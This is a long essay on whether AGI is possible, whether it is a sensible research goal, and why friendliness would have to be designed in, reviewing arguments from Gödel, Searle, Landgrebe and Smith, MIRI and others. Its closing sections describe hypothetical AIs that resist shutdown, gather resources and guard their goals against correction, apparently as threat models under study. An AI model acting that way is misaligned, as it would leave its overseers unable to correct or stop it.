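A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a statement G about numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

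The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against mechanical minds in 1961. The mathematician Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. Suppose that a computer can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can. Its theorems are then the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent and the mathematician knows that it is, so the mathematician also knows that F is consistent.
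3. The mathematician can therefore follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The computer cannot prove G.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the computer cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that mathematicians know their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's proof shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and a computer can prove that too. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's theorem. The mathematician can outdo the machine only by knowing that F is consistent, and Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that people have no general way of knowing this. F would be a full description of somebody's mathematical mind, perhaps billions of lines long, and that person might not recognise it.

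Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic. In 1902, while the second volume of his work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Penrose replied that mathematicians find and correct such errors, and that he was concerned with what they can establish beyond doubt. But a machine can also make mistakes and correct them. Turing had pointed out in 1947 that theorems like Gödel's don't limit the intelligence of a machine that can make mistakes. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley argued in reply to Lucas that humans face a similar limit, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everybody else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, and this does not make him less intelligent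 than they are.

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about numbers that no human can ever solve. He hoped the first was true but did not think he had proved it.

Even if the Gödel argument were sound, a computer could still be extremely good at mathematics. It could not see every truth that a mathematician can, but it could prove every theorem that anyone wanted for some purpose other than the argument itself. An OpenAI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is therefore compatible with the argument, though it makes the supposed gap between computers and mathematicians look much less important. Majumdar uses Gödel-style reasoning to argue instead that no program can reliably certify which systems are AGIs, which leaves open whether someone can build one.

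### Landgrebe and Smith: complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is mathematically impossible. They distinguish systems whose behaviour people can capture in equations from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. Conversation is one of their main examples of a complex system, because each remark can change what both speakers are trying to do.

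*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. The paper borrows a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, since 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. In the long run, almost every player loses about 5% a round, while a few lucky players become rich enough to pull up the average.

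A learning program faces a related difficulty. It chooses whatever model did best on past examples, and the standard theory guarantees good results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue as follows:

1. Human intelligence and the world it deals with are complex, non-ergodic systems, so they keep producing situations that past data do not represent.
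2. A computer can act only through a mathematical model, whether people write the model or a program learns it.
3. No mathematical model can capture such systems well enough to support human-level behaviour.
4. So no computer can be an AGI.

The third step does not follow from the statistics. When conditions change, the theory no longer guarantees that a model will work, but it may still work. For example, someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no guarantee of coping in Naples, but will probably manage.

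Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems fully. They reply in the book that the missing mathematics would have to be a greater advance than calculus, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof about models comparable to Turing's proof about programs that run for ever, which covers every possible program, including those nobody has written yet.

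Rapaport also doubts that an AGI needs such a good model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport would be satisfied if the cars had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, who themselves have only a rough idea of what other traffic will do.

Brains are a difficult case for Landgrebe and Smith, because brains cope with complex systems and both men, as materialists, accept that brains are purely physical. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system perfectly. If so, a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is unproved, and that simulating a brain would first require finding the equations and the starting state for about 10²⁶ particles. That is a good objection to copying a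 brain particle by particle, but most AI developers instead write a learning procedure and let the system learn the rest.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict what happens in an open environment. But people can't predict that either. A simulation of Marie Curie that responded to everything as she would have done would be generally intelligent, even if it predicted the future badly.

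Some of Landgrebe and Smith's predictions are specific enough to test. They wrote in their book that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this. In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would not cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). Taken literally, this is already false, because almost every long request is a new sequence and no training text contained a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If they mean sequences that are unlike anything in the training material, they need to specify how different the sequences must be.

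Landgrebe and Smith attribute high benchmark scores largely to leaked answers. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in which OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests make scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks cannot prove their thesis.

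If their argument were sound, there would be no superintelligence to make friendly. They draw this conclusion openly, and the book's subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reached a similar conclusion from biology in 2022. Organisms rely on noticing affordances, the opportunities for action in their surroundings. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody can list all its possible uses in advance. They argued that a program can work only with possibilities its design already covers, so it cannot discover new uses as organisms do. In *A third transition in science?* (2023), Kauffman and Roli infer that general AI is "ruled out". They do not expect a formal proof, because such a proof would have to use set theory to show that set theory does not apply.

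This argument has a gap, because it doesn't follow from being unable to list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance that a program can't find new ones. Nobody can list every English sentence, but a program with a fixed vocabulary can keep producing new ones indefinitely, and some of them describe new uses for screwdrivers.

### Van Rooij and Guerzhoy: is learning too hard?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), unlike Landgrebe and Smith, offer a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they conclude that nobody could feasibly find one by learning from examples of human behaviour.

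They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program exists. The program must fit within a given amount of memory, but it only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and Dr Ingenia only needs a modest probability of finding it.

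The standard is extremely low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which people might display 10 in a given situation. A program that chose at random would be right 1% of the time. The required margin over chance can shrink as situations get more complicated, for example as 1/n², where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. For n = 100 this margin is 0.01%, so a program that was right 1.01% of the time would meet the standard.

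Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n³. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that Dr Ingenia's problem is intractable by connecting it with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, it would solve the puzzle like this:

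1. Give the method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps enough times to make a misleading result unlikely.
4. If any of the programs clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast randomised way of solving all those problems. The theorem assumes that no such way exists, which is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P does not equal NP. Most experts believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

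Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to realistic situations would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data. This goes further than the theorem, because NP-hardness under this assumption rules out running times like n³ but doesn't show how much longer the task must take.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more basic problem. In the informal argument, the examples come from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a fast program could imitate, including the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, without showing that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

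Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012, is intractable. It would even imply that learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255 is intractable. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For instance, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves. Some learning methods also suit particular kinds of data, as convolutional networks suit photographs, but the proof uses no facts about which methods suit human behaviour.

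One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include some unlearnable examples. For example, a person might encode messages with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this is not a natural or interesting learning task. The problem might also become much easier if the examples included the person's written working. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

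Language models offer some evidence that human writing is easier to learn from than the theorem's worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems fail even the theorem's low standard. But a model that chose at random among 50,000 pieces of words would guess the next piece of a human text once in 50,000 attempts, and real models do thousands of times better on text they have never seen. One such success cannot refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with size.

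A repaired theorem might still not rule out AGI, because it would be about behaving like a human, and a machine could solve a mathematical problem by a method no human would choose. Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn cognitive scientists against treating such a machine as a model of the human mind.

### Searle: performance without understanding

Every argument so far is at least partly about what computers can do. Sharkey, comparing Dreyfus with the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, argues that Dreyfus neglected consciousness and was therefore too receptive to neural networks. John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, treated understanding as the whole issue.

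In a 1980 paper, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble characters and pass them out. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word. He later set out the argument in steps much like these:

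1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. A mind's thoughts have meaning.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Many critics reply that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and boxes might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. The critics can say that his head would then contain a second system that understands Chinese even though he does not, much as a computer can run a program written for a different kind of machine. Others propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras, to connect its symbols with the things they stand for. Searle replied that the cameras would only send in more symbols.

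The thought experiment also relies on people's intuition about something they can't really imagine. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each piece of a word. Somebody doing one a second by hand, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years for a single piece. It is hard to be sure what such a process, as a whole, would understand. Searle could fairly answer that speed doesn't affect whether symbols have meaning.

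He also compared a computer simulation of thinking to a simulation of a storm, which doesn't get anyone wet. But Rapaport points out that a computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach really does write music, good or bad. If understanding is more like composing than like a storm, a good enough simulation of understanding would be real understanding.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded human brains as machines. He held that brains produce understanding through biological "causal powers" that a program alone cannot supply, but he never identified these powers. As far as anyone can tell, each neuron responds to signals without understanding them, so a critic can ask why a brain made of neurons should understand if the Chinese room does not.

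If Searle is right, a computer that passed every test of AGI would not understand anything merely by running its program. It could still be an AGI in the sense of a machine with broad competence, and it could be friendly or unfriendly in Yudkowsky's sense, because neither definition requires understanding. The proofs and software of 2026 are not evidence against Searle, because his story already assumes that the room gives perfect answers.

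## Is general intelligence a sensible goal for research?

Even if a machine could be an AGI, it might be a mistake to aim for one. Some critics call the goal incoherent, because they think nothing could be generally intelligent. Others think the goal makes sense but does harm, by encouraging bad research or by helping companies raise money and avoid scrutiny. Mathematics and facts about human minds can help to settle whether the goal is incoherent, but whether it does harm depends more on what people have done in the name of AGI.

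### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved that all learning methods do equally well at predicting cases they have not seen, when averaged over every possible problem. This result is known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose a forecaster knows whether Monday and Tuesday were sunny (S) or rainy (R) and has to predict Wednesday. One rule predicts the same weather as Tuesday, and another predicts the opposite. There are eight possible records:

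| Mon, Tue, Wed | Same as Tuesday | Opposite of Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S, S, S | right | wrong |
| S, S, R | wrong | right |
| S, R, S | wrong | right |
| S, R, R | right | wrong |
| R, S, S | right | wrong |
| R, S, R | wrong | right |
| R, R, S | wrong | right |
| R, R, R | right | wrong |

Each of these rules, like any other, is right four times out of eight, because every pair of days is followed by sun in one record and rain in another.

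Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short proof of a general version of the no free lunch theorem. If there are k possible answers, every method gets (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases wrong on average. A machine that reads handwritten letters would therefore be wrong 25 times out of 26, but the machines post offices use are far more accurate.

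Real machines do better because the theorem counts every possible problem equally. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under this assumption, a green sky would be as likely tomorrow as a blue one even after 1,000 years of blue skies. Suppose instead that the two records with no change, SSS and RRR, each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six each have 1/12. The prediction "same as Tuesday" is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and "opposite of Tuesday" with probability 1/3.

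Under some unequal weightings of problems, all methods still perform equally well, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that weighting simple problems more heavily, as AIXI does, gives some methods an advantage. They called this result "unfortunately extremely weak" because the advantage might be tiny.

Experiments suggest that different kinds of real data have much of their structure in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note that random data can almost never be compressed. The chance of shortening it by even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000, whereas real data compresses easily. They also gave neural networks designed for photographs tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged as images. The networks still found patterns that held for new examples.

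Majumdar uses the theorem to support his view that a system can be general only relative to a stated range of tasks. But AGI doesn't need to cover every possible task. A machine that could learn every university subject and every office job would be general in the ordinary sense, even if it couldn't predict coin tosses.

### Are people general?

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His main example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they cannot hold enough positions in memory to search through them as a computer does.

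Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and today's large AI models are roughly systems of this kind. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

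LeCun, Goldfeder and two co-authors answered him in February 2026, arguing that even if brains could compute anything in theory, people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the theoretical point proves little. A 1980s home computer with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, but nobody thinks it was generally intelligent.

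Hassabis's point about chess and aircraft is better because it is about what people have done. Human abilities cover very little of the space of computable problems, but far more than a cat's do. If "general" is a matter of degree, like "tall", LeCun's objection rules out only perfect generality. LeCun's own view of intelligence also leaves room for ordinary generality. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he suggests that real intelligence is shown by solving a new problem without prior training, which is much of what other researchers mean by general intelligence.

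### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists will usually win. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, because improvements for one task undo improvements for another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made large gains by concentrating on a single problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the same AI should not both predict protein shapes and do the laundry. They accept Sutton's argument that computing power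 beats hand-built knowledge, so designers may need to know less and less about proteins, but they say the system will still benefit from concentrating on them.

The argument about energy works only if the tasks have nothing in common. A medical student who can read doesn't have to relearn reading for each new textbook. A general system can also use specialist tools. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan imagine an agent that plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. Such an agent could run a protein program in the same way. The specialist program would still be the best at its own task, but people would also have a machine that could select it when needed.

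SAI also shares some of AGI's problems. Learning to beat people at every human task is harder than beating them at most paid work, which is all OpenAI's charter requires. Somebody would have to choose the tasks used to measure learning speed, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. They think their goal points towards world models, the technology LeCun's company is developing, though they admit that the definition doesn't require any particular design. Unlike many definitions of AGI, their proposal doesn't treat human ability as the end point, which is a clear advantage.

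### Clear from far off, vague close up

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a simpler answer to the charge of incoherence. He says a goal can be clear from a distance even if it is vague up close. A driver leaving London for the Scottish Highlands knows to go north, and doesn't need to know exactly where the Highlands begin until much later.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026). She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when AI systems could only do jobs such as detecting card fraud or filtering spam, because the whole cloud lay in roughly the same direction. The best systems are now inside the cloud. They are superb at some things and poor at others, so they can meet one definition of AGI long before another. Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters, such as fully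 automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

Altman has also dismissed the term, for another reason. In August 2025 he told CNBC that a definition based on doing much of the world's work has to change as that work changes, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI … is not a super useful term* (2025).

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AGI would be a milestone even if everyone agreed on a definition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which had an unmistakable test and an immediate effect on the world. After a company declared AGI, other people would still have to develop products, retrain staff and change laws, which Kapoor and Narayanan expect to take decades. Whether a machine can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients.

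AGI research has no single endpoint, which is a good reason not to plan around the day somebody announces AGI, but a weaker reason to abandon the research. Cancer research has no single endpoint either, because cancer is many diseases, but it has saved a great many lives.

### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues from universities, companies and other organisations argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

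"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" describes a trap called the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. For example, OpenAI's charter defined AGI by the work it could do, while the company's reported agreement with Microsoft defined it by $100 billion of profit.

"Supercharging bad science" happens when a claim is too vague for an experiment to refute. One group of researchers built a model that could link objects with their wider visual context, and presented this as evidence of "imagination" without showing that it was the same ability people have.

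Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "presuming value-neutrality" to mean treating a choice about values as purely technical, and they give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. They argue that defining "intelligence", like defining "health", requires a value judgment, because anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having.

In a "goal lottery", a research goal is chosen because of luck or money rather than on merit. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and interest revived partly because suitable computer chips happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the same risk when labs pursue benchmark records or define AGI by economic value. They are wary even of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he designed to encourage new ideas, because publicity has turned them into another contest for the top score.

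Developers build up "generality debt" when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, from handling many tasks to doing things that surprise people. A lab that promises a general machine without choosing among these meanings has also put off deciding how to test the machine.

"Normalized exclusion" means leaving people out of decisions that affect them. The paper's example is image-recognition software that labeled Black people as gorillas, a problem that persisted more than eight years after people first reported it.

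That software was a narrow system, and researchers chased benchmark records long before AGI became fashionable. Giving up AGI as a goal would therefore not remove these problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes them worse, and they don't measure by how much. Generality debt is more closely tied to AGI. A machine intended for everything can't be tested the way an engineer tests a bridge, with the loads it will have to carry, because nobody can list all the demands on the machine.

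The paper recommends stating goals much more specifically, pursuing many goals by many methods, and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing the goals. This could mean sharing computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers should keep the goal and define it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels of AGI. They admit they cannot rule this out. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unites the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also expect words like "intelligence" to attract hype however carefully researchers define them.

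If the field must have one overarching goal, some researchers would choose supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what is good for them at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this goal, like AGI, could make them seem to agree when they don't. But it leads more naturally to practical tests, such as whether a diagnostic tool helped the patients of a particular hospital.

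### Money, power and ideology

Other critics think the vagueness of AGI is useful to the people selling it. In *AI Generated Business* (2024), the technology journalist Brian Merchant describes a 2019 public interview in which Altman said of OpenAI's plans to make money, "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue." The company had told investors that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to pay them back. OpenAI later made money from ChatGPT subscriptions.

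*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" to mean promises so large and distant that almost nobody can check them. A company with a narrowly defined product, such as insulin, will struggle to recover if the product fails, but a company promising AGI can keep investors interested by changing what it means by AGI or when it expects to build it. OpenAI's funding round of April 2025, worth up to $40 billion, was the largest any private technology company had raised.

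The charge that the industry's promises can't be checked is partly right. OpenAI's promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity has no date and no agreed test. But the company has also set a target of March 2028 for its automated AI researcher, and outsiders will be able to see if it misses that target.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry that also published Merchant's report, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" in *The AGI Mythology* (2025), because a technology that will supposedly solve everything can be used to justify any expense or harm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent $1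 billion on ambitious AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and missed its own targets.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) go further and call AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract. They point to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to "crash wages" while making goods almost free, and to Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of computing power in place of a basic income. They also connect promises of AGI with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 but the Senate later removed from the bill.

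These are good reasons to distrust claims about AGI from people who are raising money or opposing regulation, but they do not show that the technology will fail. Hanna and Bender described ChatGPT as proficient only at predicting words, which is a poor description now that language models prove major theorems and complete long software projects. Their questions about wages and public services matter more if the technology succeeds.

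In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres criticise the beliefs behind AGI, arguing that much of the drive to build it comes from a set of overlapping movements. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, spells out the acronym on its page *TESCREAL* as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to overcome human limits, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

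Gebru and Torres trace the values of these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to "improve" populations by controlling who had children. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes from eugenics remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

The early history of AGI supports part of this account. Goertzel was a transhumanist, Kurzweil predicted a merger of people and machines, and Klein helped to organise the first workshop because he wanted to live for ever. But a goal with bad origins can still be worth pursuing. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also pioneered regression, a statistical method researchers now use to detect discrimination in pay.

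Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on this history. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report, Gebru and Torres think nobody can properly test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it for any environment.

### Would narrower goals have worked as well?

Defenders of AGI can answer that the broad goal has already produced many of the specific results its critics want. Researchers once built separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions. OpenAI aimed to build general intelligence and invested in one model trained on text of every kind. GPT-3 learned to translate from this training, and its successors learned to write software and prove theorems. A translation company would have had little reason to train its model on computer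 code, or to keep spending billions once its translations were good enough.

Critics can reply that many of the necessary inventions came from narrower goals. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation. Chip companies developed graphics processors for video games. Researchers showed how well neural networks could work by using them to recognise photographs.

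AlphaFold supports both sides. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly count it as a success for specialisation, since its designers set out to solve one scientific problem. But Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind to build AGI, and the company spent years teaching neural networks to play games before it turned to proteins. In this case, the goal of building AGI attracted the people and money that made a specialised system possible.

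Research with narrower goals produced many of the parts, but it is hard to name a narrow goal that would have led a company to combine them in a single enormous model. The model's range of abilities became clear only after somebody had paid to build it. Nobody can test whether a narrower goal would have led to the same model, and the money might have done more good elsewhere.

A broad goal was not enough by itself. Cyc and OpenCog aimed at general intelligence, and neither came close. The engineers who built language models had a specific target, to predict the next word slightly better, and they could measure their progress long before anyone agreed on what AGI meant.

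## Why would friendliness have to be designed in?

The builders of an AGI might hope that it will be friendly without special effort, or that they can make it friendly once it works. The founders of friendly AI thought both hopes were mistaken. Yudkowsky (2006) argued this at length in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book that came out in 2008. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) condensed the case into five claims, which lead to a conclusion about design:

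1. Intelligence explosion: a machine that can improve its own design could quickly become far more intelligent than people.
2. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so high intelligence would not by itself make the machine's goals good.
3. Instrumental convergence: whatever its final goal, the machine would probably seek to survive, gather resources and keep that goal.
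4. Complexity of value: what people care about is too complicated to fit into a short instruction, or for a machine to hit on by chance.
5. Fragility of value: a goal that left out one important value could lose almost everything worth having.
6. So designers must give the machine the right goals before it becomes too powerful for anyone to correct.

### The five claims

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the first of these machines "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" (quoted in Gizmodo) to tell people how to keep it under control. Friendly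 AI is largely an attempt to meet that condition.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form. He pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. One such agent would be a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Yudkowsky had already criticized the opposite assumption, which he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody should expect giant cheesecakes without a reason to think it would want to bake them.

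Even a system built only to count sand might do harm if that helped it count. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any goal-driven system would protect itself, acquire resources and guard its utility function against change. His usual example was a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It could therefore act selfishly or greedily without anyone programming it to.

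Designers might try to prevent such behaviour by giving the machine a kinder goal, such as making people happy. MIRI worried that the machine would then turn the pleasure centres in people's brains up to maximum, because the goal leaves out friendship, freedom and most other things that people want besides pleasure. MIRI also argued that even an idealised account of human values has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program could state it.

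A long account with one mistake might be little better. A caller who gets nine of the ten digits in a telephone number right does not reach somebody 90% similar to the right person. MIRI imagined aliens who share nearly all human values but hardly ever get bored. They might use most of their computing power to replay a single wonderful experience, changing only the colours of a few pixels each time.

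Each claim does a different job, and the conclusion changes if one of them is false:

| False claim | What no longer follows |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence explosion | That designers must succeed at the first attempt. They might have years to notice bad goals and correct them. |
| Orthogonality | That friendliness needs its own design work. Making the machine intelligent enough might also make it good. |
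| Instrumental convergence | That indifference is dangerous. The sand-counter might leave people alone. |
| Complexity of value | That the right goal is hard to state. A sentence or two might do. |
| Fragility of value | That the goal must be very accurate. A rough version might produce a rather good future. |

### Why friendliness could not wait

Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map on which humans occupy one tiny circle. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Friendly designs also occupy a small part of the map, so a project that aimed only at intelligence would need great luck to produce one.

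Adding friendliness afterwards would mean changing the goals of a working AGI, which the AGI would have a reason to prevent. The rest of its design might also be unsuitable for keeping friendly goals intact. MIRI wanted the machine's goals to survive a billion rewrites of its own code. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting them, a billion rewrites would corrupt them about 1,000 times. At one in a trillion, the chance of any corruption would be about one in 1,000. A crude AI that altered itself at random and kept whatever worked might be able to start an intelligence explosion, but it would be far less reliable than that. MIRI therefore described friendliness as a large but limited extra difficulty. Careless projects could skip the extra work and finish sooner, so MIRI thought a careful project would need an advantage.

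People often objected that designing in friendliness was pointless, because an AI that could edit its own code would simply delete it. Yudkowsky answered that being able to change one's motives is different from wanting to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not want people to die. His essay *Ghosts in the Machine* adds that a friendly AI is not a selfish AI with a conscience attached, since the decision to delete the conscience would have to come from the AI's own code. This is a good reply, because if instrumental convergence is true, an AI would have reason to preserve its goals whether they were good or bad.

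The map of possible minds is less persuasive. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a working car. Toyota still makes Corollas reliably because its engineers know how to produce an arrangement that works. If so few designs work, nobody will produce one by accident, but that doesn't show how hard it is to produce one on purpose. Yudkowsky's case also depends on the claim that AI researchers had no comparable knowledge of how to choose a machine's goals, which was true in 2006.

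### Would intelligence explode?

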